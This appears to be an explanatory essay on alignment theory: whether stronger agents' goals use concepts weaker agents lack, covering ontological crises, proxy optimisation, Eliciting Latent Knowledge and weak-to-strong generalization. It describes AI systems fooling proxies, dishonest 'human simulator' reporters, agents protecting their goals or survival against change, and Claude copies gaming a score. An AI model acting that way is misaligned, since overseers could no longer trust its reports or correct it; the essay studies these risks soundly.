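A more capable agent may use concepts that nobody else has and still want something that everyone understands. Much of AlphaZero's network remains unexplained, but its goal is to win at chess, and any beginner can state that goal and check whether it has been achieved. Likewise, the doctor could think about bacteria all day and want only for nobody in town to be coughing, which the neighbour can check by listening. A gap in concepts becomes a gap in goals when the goal itself includes a concept that others lack, as when the doctor wants strain B extinct. No experiment has measured how often this happens as agents become more capable, so the debate relies mostly on arguments and very simple models.

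### The compression argument

In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that capable agents would come to want things framed in their own new concepts. He offered it as his version of a worry of Yudkowsky's and did not claim to endorse it. The argument assumes that intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns. An agent that finds a pattern can store it in place of the details it explains, so more intelligent agents should have more compressed representations. Agents also have to represent their goals, and if the same pressure toward compression acts on those, they will come to want things that are simple to describe in their new concepts.

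One of Ngo's examples is a goal about air. Someone who thinks of air as a basic substance can want more of it. After they learn that air is about 78 per cent nitrogen and 21 per cent oxygen, they have to decide whether mixtures with slightly different proportions, or at unusual pressures, still count as air. It's easier to replace "air" with a more clearly defined concept, such as "gas". A later theory may make "gas" unclear too, and then the goal would change again.

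Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are ones an agent can score piece by piece and add up over a very large region. Making as many copies of a particular molecule as possible is such a goal, but promoting justice isn't, because nobody could measure the amount of justice in a cubic nanometre. Even adding a limit like "in this room" makes a goal more complicated, because what counts as a room depends on human customs. He compares these simplest goals to the view of some philosophers that only the total amount of pleasure matters.

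Yudkowsky replied that his own argument didn't depend on the goals being simple. When Ngo pressed him for a number, he guessed that one in four uncontrolled superintelligent systems would spend most of its resources on tiny, meaningless patterns. He said the guess could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and added that he would not be shocked if AI systems had goals far more complicated than human ones.

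A simple goal may also be easy to share. A chemist could draw the molecule for the neighbour, who could then understand what the agent was making. Compression therefore creates a gap only when a goal with a short description in the new ontology has no manageable description in the old one.

### How goals change with the ontology

Suppose a map takes each goal in the old ontology to its nearest equivalent in the new one. The map may merge goals that used to be distinct. An ancient astronomer who wanted to visit the morning star and another who wanted to visit the evening star had different goals until people learned that both stars are Venus. The new ontology may also contain goals that no old goal maps to, such as detecting gravitational waves.

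Ngo and a critic disagreed about how much merging to expect. The critic expected that a list of every old goal with the same translation as a goal G would contain little besides G, or f⁻¹[f(G)] ≈ G, where f is the translation. On this view, intelligence lets the agent describe its goal more briefly without changing the goal. For example, an agent's goal might be to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. After it learns about even numbers, it can describe this goal as "pick an even number", but it accepts the same choices as before.

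Ngo answered with the example of wanting to reach the edge of the earth. A person who knows that the earth is round could keep that exact goal only by also keeping an imaginary physics in which the earth is flat. They would more likely adopt a similar goal, such as going into space or reaching the poles, and the same few new goals would replace many other old ones.

The critic's example works only for numbers up to ten. Within that range, an observer who knew only the original list would predict the agent perfectly. But if the agent later comes across 12, which is even but not on the list, it has to decide whether the list or the concept "even" captured what it wanted.

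### Do more capable people have simpler goals?

Other commenters thought the evidence from animals and people supports the opposite view. A dog has more complex goals than a single-celled paramecium, and a person has more complex goals than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao presumably has a more compressed understanding of calculus than most people do, but he seems to want to prove theorems that many of them could not state. As agents become more capable, they may represent each thing more compactly but represent more things.

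This is a good objection to the claim that goals become simple, but it makes a concept gap look more likely. Tao's goals are framed in concepts that others lack, and they arise from the variety of what he understands. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to expect such variety in living things. Their sense of good and bad comes from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, so the paper concludes that no single formula can replace them. A trained system has a different history, so this conclusion may not apply to it.

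Ngo raised two further objections himself. The first is that heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use, so a capable agent keeps many of its old concepts alongside the new ones, just as a park ranger who learns evolutionary theory still needs to remember facts about each animal. If goals work the same way, a stronger agent could often still state its goals in a weaker agent's terms. The second is that an agent has a motive to protect its current goals, because if they change, nobody may be left to pursue them. It might even give up some capability to keep them. Ngo also conceded that nobody can yet rigorously justify the main premise, which is about how intelligence reshapes representations.

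### Ontological crises and the diamond maximiser

When an agent's model of the world changes, a goal it tries to keep may no longer refer to anything in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis and gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms. A goal about raw sensor readings would avoid the crisis, but the agent could then achieve it by tampering with the sensor.

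People go through something similar. Pärnpuu's *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) describes a devout Christian who loses her faith but keeps helping the poor, now out of common decency. Other goals can't be saved this way, such as a person's goal of finding their sister once they learn they never had one.

The usual AI example is a system that makes as much diamond as possible. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on Arbital, the online encyclopedia Yudkowsky started, defines the goal exactly. The system's score is the total time (strictly, the total spacetime interval) that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms, where any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon. Few goals are easier to define, so any trouble with this one should be worse for goals like human happiness.

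*Ontology identification* supposes that the programmers know about atoms but have never heard of nuclei. In the system's model, each carbon atom is a basic object with the label 6. To measure diamond, the system counts objects labelled 6 that are bound to exactly four others. It can consider only universes made of such atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum effects, a person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, but the system has no rule for making that change. Its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this imaginary computer and no longer values real ones.

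This failure depends on the rigid design, since a more flexible system could change its model. But Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that such a system would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. If the new representation has no objects labelled 6, the score would lose its meaning at that point.

Even a successful translation requires answering new questions. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. A diamond made of it counts under the definition above, which allows a carbon nucleus to have any number of neutrons. Programmers who knew only about atoms could not have written that clause or had an opinion about it. *Ontology identification* compares this to meeting a chimpanzee for the first time. Someone who has met only people and rocks can easily tell what is a person. Once they learn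 that minds are made of parts, they have to decide how much to care about an animal that has some of those parts. Two agents can therefore start with the same goal, and one can end up with a version that the other can't state, just by learning more.

### A small worked translation

De Blanc also proposed a method for carrying a goal into a new model. Each model consists of a list of states, the effects of each action, and what the agent observes in each state. The method looks for a function φ that gives, for each new state s, the probability φ(t|s) that it corresponds to an old state t. The value of the new state is then the average value of its old equivalents:

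U_new(s) = sum over t of φ(t|s) × U_old(t)

The method searches for φ together with a function that translates old states into new ones, and chooses the pair that makes the two models as interchangeable as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action with that model and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same result as it would from the new model directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict the same observations.

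De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. The table gives the best translation that a computer search found. The last column applies this translation to a second goal that was not part of the original test, standing on the second square from the left.

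| New square | Old equivalent | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the first goal still walks to the right end, as most people would expect. The second goal makes the middle square worth half as much as the target, although it's not clear that the agent should want it at all.

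Suppose that an agent with the five-square model wants to stand exactly in the middle. No goal in the four-square model translates into this one, because the middle square always gets roughly the average value of its two neighbours and so can't be worth more than both. The agent with the better model can hold the other agent's goals almost intact, but not the other way round. A square translated from the four-square model to the five-square model and back returns as itself at least 85 per cent of the time, but the middle square of the five-square model survives the opposite round trip only 28 per cent of the time. De Blanc describes both round trips as close to perfect, which overstates the second.

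De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also matches states by how they behave, which may not be what the agent cares about. For example, the method would probably treat carbon-14 as carbon, since they undergo the same chemical reactions. But predictions about chemistry don't determine whether an agent should value carbon-14.

### Predictive, action and reflective concepts

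Some concepts are more likely than others to survive such changes. Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* in effect ranks three kinds of concept by how likely people and AI systems are to share them. Concepts used only to predict the natural world, such as the electron, are the most likely to be shared, followed by concepts about what an agent can do with things. For instance, a branch that a cat can climb is not "climbable" for a cow.

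The last category is reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the agent's own workings. Yudkowsky's example was "easy to understand". Ease is not a property of the environment, and an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky allowed that the system might still have a concept matching "easy to understand", since the idea is so general.

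This matters for goals because Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective. People care about their own happiness and pain, and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot only wants less blue in the world, its goal concerns the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

One reply was that human values depend on what goes on inside people, but so do predictions about people. An efficient model of human society would therefore include human values as variables. It might even include the values that people are moving towards, the way an adult can guess what a young cousin will come to care about. Ideals that people never live up to would also help with prediction, just as knowing the right answer makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. *AI 68 Remarkably Reasonable Reactions* similarly suggests that a system with alien concepts would want concepts closer to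 human ones because predicting people is so valuable. The commenter expected an AI system to represent these values but saw little reason for it to adopt them.

Wentworth answered Yudkowsky a year and a half later. He wasn't confident, but he thought "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any system that models people. He did not, however, expect an AI system to use the concept in its own thinking as a person does.

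So a concept that is reflective for one agent can be an ordinary predictive concept for another agent that studies the first. A weaker agent might therefore be able to represent some of a stronger agent's reflective concepts. One participant suggested that where a person thinks about willpower, an AI system might think about power consumption or computing threads, which engineers can measure. However, the reply about predicting people applies better to the stronger agent, because it can model a simpler mind in detail, while the weaker agent would have to model a mind more complicated than its own. Goals about a stronger agent's internal states are therefore among the hardest for a weaker agent to represent.

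*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* sorts concepts by subject instead. It expects perceptual concepts, such as "dog" and "round", to stay much the same once a system has learned them, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. It expects theoretical concepts in physics and mathematics to become alien, since people have often replaced their own. Physics has changed completely since ancient Greece, while the concept of a dog hardly has. Agents also invent specialised concepts for particular purposes, and would never come up with "pawn", for example, unless they were already thinking about chess.

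The two schemes seem to conflict over physics, since the electron is a theoretical concept and also Yudkowsky's example of likely overlap. Both could be right, because a system with better physics might keep electrons as a useful approximation, as engineers keep Newton's laws, and add concepts that people don't have. Specialised concepts may also be unfamiliar but easy to learn, just as a child who knows the purpose of chess can learn what a pawn is in a minute.

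### Final goals and subgoals

Agents often develop theoretical and specialised concepts while pursuing something else, so it is important to distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues because they help. When AlphaZero moves its bishop to provoke a pawn advance, the subgoal is to weaken the black king, but the final goal is still to win. A club player may not see the point of the move. Observers who understand only the final goal can judge the result, but they can't easily judge the plan in advance. That is acceptable in chess, where a lost game does little harm, but much less so when a failed plan can't be undone.

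Conversely, an agent with a baffling final goal may have familiar subgoals, because it still needs money, energy and time. The neighbour may not know what strain B is but still understand that the doctor wants a bigger laboratory. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that AI systems lack the drive of living things to maintain themselves, and so do not value survival at the expense of others. This may be true of survival as a final goal, but a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep running, so it could still want to survive as a subgoal.

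A subgoal can also turn into a final goal. Ngo argues that wanting a subgoal is roughly the same as believing that it would help, and that even final goals resemble beliefs that something would be good. People often come to value a means for its own sake, as when someone takes up chess to make friends and ends up caring about beautiful endgames. If trained systems do this too, a concept that began as part of a plan could become part of a final goal. In this way, a system trained for an ordinary purpose could acquire a final goal that its users can't state.

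### The effect of human language and feedback

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that learning a language means learning the ontology built into it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* applies this to goals, arguing that human-like concepts will at least be available to shape what AI systems want. Natural selection, which Yudkowsky often compares to AI training, had no ready-made concepts to work with.

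But a system can know a concept without being motivated by it. A good actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about systems with strange motives, but still says that depending on them to turn down power over people is extremely dangerous.

Human feedback pushes goals towards shared concepts, because people reward what they can see and describe. But it can't separate two goals that agree in every case the raters judge. Raters who checked only the numbers 1 to 10 would give the same score to a system that had memorised 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 as to one whose goal was even numbers. Raters in the diamond example would reward the system for ordinary diamonds and never mention carbon-14. Feedback can therefore settle how a goal applies to familiar cases, but the system's own concepts determine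 how it applies to the rest. When the score in trial-and-error training comes from a game or from whether a program works, training rewards any concept that helps, whether or not people have it.

The likelihood that a stronger agent's goal uses only shared concepts therefore depends a good deal on what the goal is about.

| Kind of goal | Reasons to expect shared concepts | Reasons to expect unshared concepts |
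|---|---|---|
| A result that people specified, such as winning a game | People stated it in their own terms | Training may instil a different goal that gives the same results in familiar cases |
| Everyday objects | Perceptual concepts seem to change little as agents improve | New knowledge creates borderline cases, as with chimpanzees |
| Physics or mathematics | Older theories remain useful as approximations | New theories contain goals that the old ones can't express |
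| What an agent can do | Agents with similar bodies and tools face similar choices | Different abilities lead agents to classify things differently |
| The stronger agent's own internal states | Others can measure some of them from outside | A weaker agent would have to model a more complicated mind |
| Human values | They help to predict people, and human writing is full of them | A system may represent them without wanting them, or extend them differently to new cases |
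| Subgoals | Most agents need resources such as energy and time | Detailed plans often depend on specialised concepts |

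## What can a weaker agent represent when it lacks the concept?

An agent that lacks a concept in another agent's goal may still be able to refer to the goal, predict what the other agent will bring about, judge the results, or help achieve them. Referring to the goal is the easiest, because people constantly use words for things they can't identify.

### Referring to what experts distinguish

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought of each as a common tree that sheds its leaves, so his two concepts were the same. But his word "elm" still referred to elms, so if he had bet that a tree was an elm and it turned out to be a beech, he would have lost.

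He explained this by a "division of linguistic labor". People who wear gold rings care whether the metal is gold, but few of them can test it. They use "gold" for whatever experts would identify as gold, and consult an expert if in doubt. Similarly, a neighbour who hears the doctor mention "strain B" can ask whether Alice has it. The question is about the right bacteria even if the neighbour knows only that strain B worries the doctor.

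Reference can work even where there are no experts. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. He argued that "water" on Earth still meant only H₂O, because people used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in their own lakes, and finding out what counts as the same can take any amount of research. The neighbour could likewise point at Alice and talk about "whatever she has" long before anyone discovered bacteria. (But Alice may have two infections, just as someone who points at a glass to explain "water" may be pointing at gin.)

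Externalism is the view that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. New Statesman (2025) quotes one philosopher as saying "We're all externalists now", which slightly exaggerates, since some who follow Noam Chomsky still treat meanings as mental. But few would deny that people can talk about elms without being able to recognise one.

Putnam's account is of limited help to a weaker agent because it requires cooperation with the experts. Someone who doubts a jeweller can take the ring to another. But if the only expert on a goal is the agent pursuing it, the weaker agent can only ask that agent whether the goal is harmless, which is like asking the seller to value the ring. The phrase "whatever that agent is pursuing" always refers to the right goal because it would refer to any goal the agent had. If the goal changed overnight, the phrase would refer to the new one,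 and the weaker agent wouldn't notice.

### From a pointer to the thing itself

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* asks which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model. He was writing about AI systems that have to work out what human concepts refer to, but the neighbour has the same problem with the doctor's concepts. Wentworth thinks that very different minds could recognise some of the same referents, such as the pattern that trees share.

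A pattern can exist without anyone having a pointer to it. Strain B, long infections in general, and everything the doctor's pills cure are all real patterns. The neighbour can say "whatever the doctor is trying to get rid of" without knowing which of these patterns the phrase refers to.

A vague pointer can also leave a decision to whoever understands more. Suppose an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat asks a modern visitor whether animals have souls. The visitor could explain why "soul" is the wrong concept, or could guess what the altruist wanted to know, perhaps whether animals can suffer, and answer that. Some alignment researchers call this the pointer resolution problem. They worry about an AI system whose designers aim it at a concept that is still fuzzy in the system's own model. The system might behave well until it met a case like carbon-14 in the diamond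 example, and then have to choose how to extend the concept. Similarly, a neighbour who asked the doctor to end "the long sickness" might never learn that the doctor had to decide whether the request covered healthy carriers.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* discusses a game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player asked to guess the next move can only suggest whatever looks best, and would suggest the same move whichever player's turn it was. The weak player can still predict that Kasparov will win, which is a real prediction because many possible final positions would refute it.

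Chess ratings quantify such predictions. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives an expected average of 0.91. Ratings come from past results alone, so a forecaster who doesn't know how a knight moves can use the formula as well as a grandmaster can.

The essay's other example is a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can predict the destination, even without knowing where the ride starts. Predicting the destination requires knowing that the driver wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

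The passenger's prediction works only because the passenger knows the goal and can recognise an airport. If the passenger knew just that the driver was competent, they could predict only that the car will end up wherever the driver wants, which no destination could refute. The neighbour's prediction about strain B, that the doctor will succeed, is not much better. The doctor can identify the outcomes it rules out, but the neighbour can identify only those that also show up in something familiar, such as the number of long coughs.

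The neighbour could try to infer the doctor's goal from the doctor's behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. *The Pointers Problem* points out that people's choices can't reveal how much they care about strangers whom those choices never affect. Behaviour also depends on what an agent believes. A doctor who wrongly thinks a village is free of strain B will ignore the village, just as a doctor who didn't care about it would.

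### Judging results by a proxy

An agent that can't measure whether a goal has been achieved can measure a proxy that usually accompanies success. The neighbour might judge the doctor's plans by how few long coughs follow. The loss from using a proxy depends on how closely it tracks the goal and how many plans there are to choose from.

Suppose that the proxy and the true value both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. Between two random plans, the proxy then picks the better one about 80 per cent of the time. If P is the proxy reading and V the true value, each measured in standard deviations from its average, then:

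V = 0.8 × P + 0.6 × E

E is an error that averages zero and is independent of P, so choosing a plan for its high P doesn't change the average E. Among 1,000 plans, the highest P is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the chosen plan an average true value of 0.8 × 3.24, or about 2.6. A perfect judge would get 3.24. The plan chosen by proxy is still better than about 99.5 per cent of the plans, so even a fairly coarse substitute for a missing concept can be useful.

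This result can fail if the proxy occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose that for one plan in 1,000, the proxy reads 6 standard deviations above the mean whatever the true value. For the neighbour, such a plan could be a drug that stops the cough without killing the bacteria. The correlation falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, but the results of a long search change completely. The table gives the average true value of the chosen plan.

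| Number of plans | Perfect judge | Proxy with normal errors | Proxy that one plan in 1,000 fools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.08 | 0.00 |

If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the gap between the proxy and a perfect judge widens as the search grows, but the chosen plan keeps getting better. If the proxy greatly overrates some plans, a wider search eventually makes the outcome worse. A search over 10,000 plans usually includes about ten of these, so it chooses one of them, and that plan's true value is no better than average.

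The fooling plans are a simple example of heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values aren't, the very highest readings come mostly from errors. If instead a few plans are enormously better than the rest and the errors are modest, the highest readings come mostly from plans that really are good.

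The table also assumes that someone draws the plans at random. A stronger agent that wants a high reading can look for plans that fool the proxy, and may find one in a single attempt where a random search needs 1,000. It can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds to rank. People rank a world lower if they notice mass graves in the news, but not if the killings appear in no picture. The system could conclude that people prefer unreported mass killings to reported ones.

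Using several proxies helps if their errors are independent. If four such proxies each have a correlation of 0.8 with the true value, their average has a correlation of about 0.94, and the best of 1,000 plans then scores about 3.0. But proxies with independent errors are hard to find for an agent that lacks the concept. The neighbour could count long coughs, hospital admissions and days off school, and all three would miss healthy carriers. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many cameras, but don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a powerful system can find ways round them.

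### Asking the stronger agent

The neighbour could also ask the doctor. Christiano and colleagues studied how to make an AI system answer such questions honestly. In their example of the guarded diamond, the system has a predictor, which forecasts the camera footage, and a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal activity. People train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves, hoping it will also answer the ones they can't.

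Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" looks up what the predictor's model contains about the diamond and expresses it in human concepts. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the simulator that it is safe.

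The simulator and the translator agree whenever people can tell what happened, and those are the only cases people can label correctly. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel one training case in 100, a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 100 per cent, while a perfect translator scores 99.

Christiano and colleagues tried to find a penalty that would make training favour the translator. One idea is to penalise complexity, since the translator needs only a mapping from one set of concepts to the other, while the simulator needs a whole model of how a person thinks. But the mapping may get more complex as the predictor's model grows, while the model of a person stays the same size, so the simulator could eventually be simpler. The penalty would therefore tend to fail where the gap between the agents is largest.

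A penalty on computing time looked more promising. The translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to compute from scratch what a person would infer. The penalty fails if the human reasoning in the training cases is easy to reproduce, though a well-chosen set of hard cases might avoid this problem.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that use the last things the predictor works out, such as the finished video, since an honest reporter can answer before then. Its counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft hasn't happened yet. A dishonest reporter could answer at that point, sooner than an honest one.

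The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes later proposals that reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, as a translator's would. A dishonest reporter can defeat these proposals by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the footage. None of this proves that the problem is insoluble, and in 2021 Christiano and colleagues weren't sure that it had any fundamental difficulty.

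### Questions that a translator could not answer

Even a perfect translator wouldn't give the neighbour the concept of strain B. Christiano and colleagues aimed only at "narrow elicitation", or honest answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him answer "7". They would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people expect no better one. But if the machines also made Bob say that the capital of France is Paris, it would be wrong to report that he learned it at school, because people have a definite idea of how someone comes to know a capital city, and the machines don't fit it.

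Questions that rely on a mistaken concept are harder to answer. Suppose people think flu comes from bad air, which they call miasma, and ten guests fall ill at a party. If a virus made them ill, Christiano and colleagues think a stronger agent should confirm that there was miasma, because the virus causes the pattern of illness that people use the word to explain. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say there was no miasma, even though they look just as ill. So a stronger agent can sometimes give useful answers using concepts it knows are wrong.

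Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough. If people can check that they are safe, well fed and free to think, they can leave the questions they don't understand to their future selves. Each person chooses which version of themselves to trust tomorrow, and that version chooses the next, until one of them has the concepts to judge the original plan. On this view, the neighbour doesn't need to understand strain B today, as long as nothing irreversible happens before they do.

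That proviso is a large one, and small errors at each step could also add up. Christiano and colleagues imagine an advertisement so well designed that someone who watches it decides, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, though nothing would look wrong on any single day. They suggest asking the AI system how the person would have turned out after watching other advertisements that seemed equally harmless. If hardly any of those versions of the person care about paperclips, something is wrong, and the person can learn this without understanding how the advertisement works. They admit that the test can fail. If people stayed sane only in ordinary air and slowly lost their sanity in most other mixtures of gases, comparing the mixtures would make sanity look like the anomaly.

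### Getting a goal achieved without fully grasping it

A weaker agent can serve a goal that it doesn't understand by obeying instructions or by protecting whatever the stronger agent will need later. The neighbour can keep the doctor's laboratory supplied with money and electricity. Christiano and colleagues use the same idea in the other direction, where an AI system could keep people safe and their options open without knowing what they will eventually want.

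A weaker agent can also train a stronger one to do what it can't do itself. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large experiments on this at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They then measured how far the larger model rose above its teacher:

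performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, and larger students recovered less than smaller ones with the same teacher. The results were worst when the labels recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred, where students typically recovered about 10 per cent.

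Changes to the training helped in some cases. Burns and colleagues raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the most unequal pair by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers even when the teacher disagreed. For chess, training in stages worked better, with each model teaching a slightly larger one.

The student could outdo its teacher because it had already learned about the tasks in its earlier training. The teacher's labels only had to indicate which of the student's abilities to use. A student with enough data and training to fit the labels perfectly would copy every mistake and do no better than its teacher. In practice the students did copy some mistakes, and those with much weaker teachers often got worse late in training. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

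*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains part of this mathematically. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. For squared errors, this resembles Pythagoras's theorem. If the teacher's error is 25 and their disagreement is 9, the student's error is at most 16. The paper also finds that the student's success is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and what the training rewards, and it warns against training for too long.

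A concept gap produces the kind of mistake that is hardest to train away. If the neighbour labels patients for strain B, random slips will tend to cancel out over many patients. But the neighbour will label every healthy carrier as clear, and a student can easily learn that rule and would learn it better with more labels.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiments may be easier than the real problem. A future system would probably be very good at predicting people, and so at copying human mistakes, whereas their student models may not have been able to imitate a small model easily. The students' training data also included a great deal of human writing about similar tasks. People already had every concept involved, so the experiments show that a strong model can work out what a weak teacher means, but not that it would do so for a concept that no person has.

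Later work has recovered far more of the gap. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a test that used an open model with about 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with about 4 billion as the student. Two human researchers spent a week on the best existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's own model, then worked for five more days and reached 97 per cent, for about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that nine copies took part and that the improvement did not carry over to production.

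Anthropic reports in its technical account that the copies sometimes gamed the score in ways nobody had expected, and it now regards designing good tests as the main bottleneck. The score depends on knowing the correct answers. A weaker agent that lacked the concept would not have them, so it could not search for a better method in this way or tell whether its current method was working.
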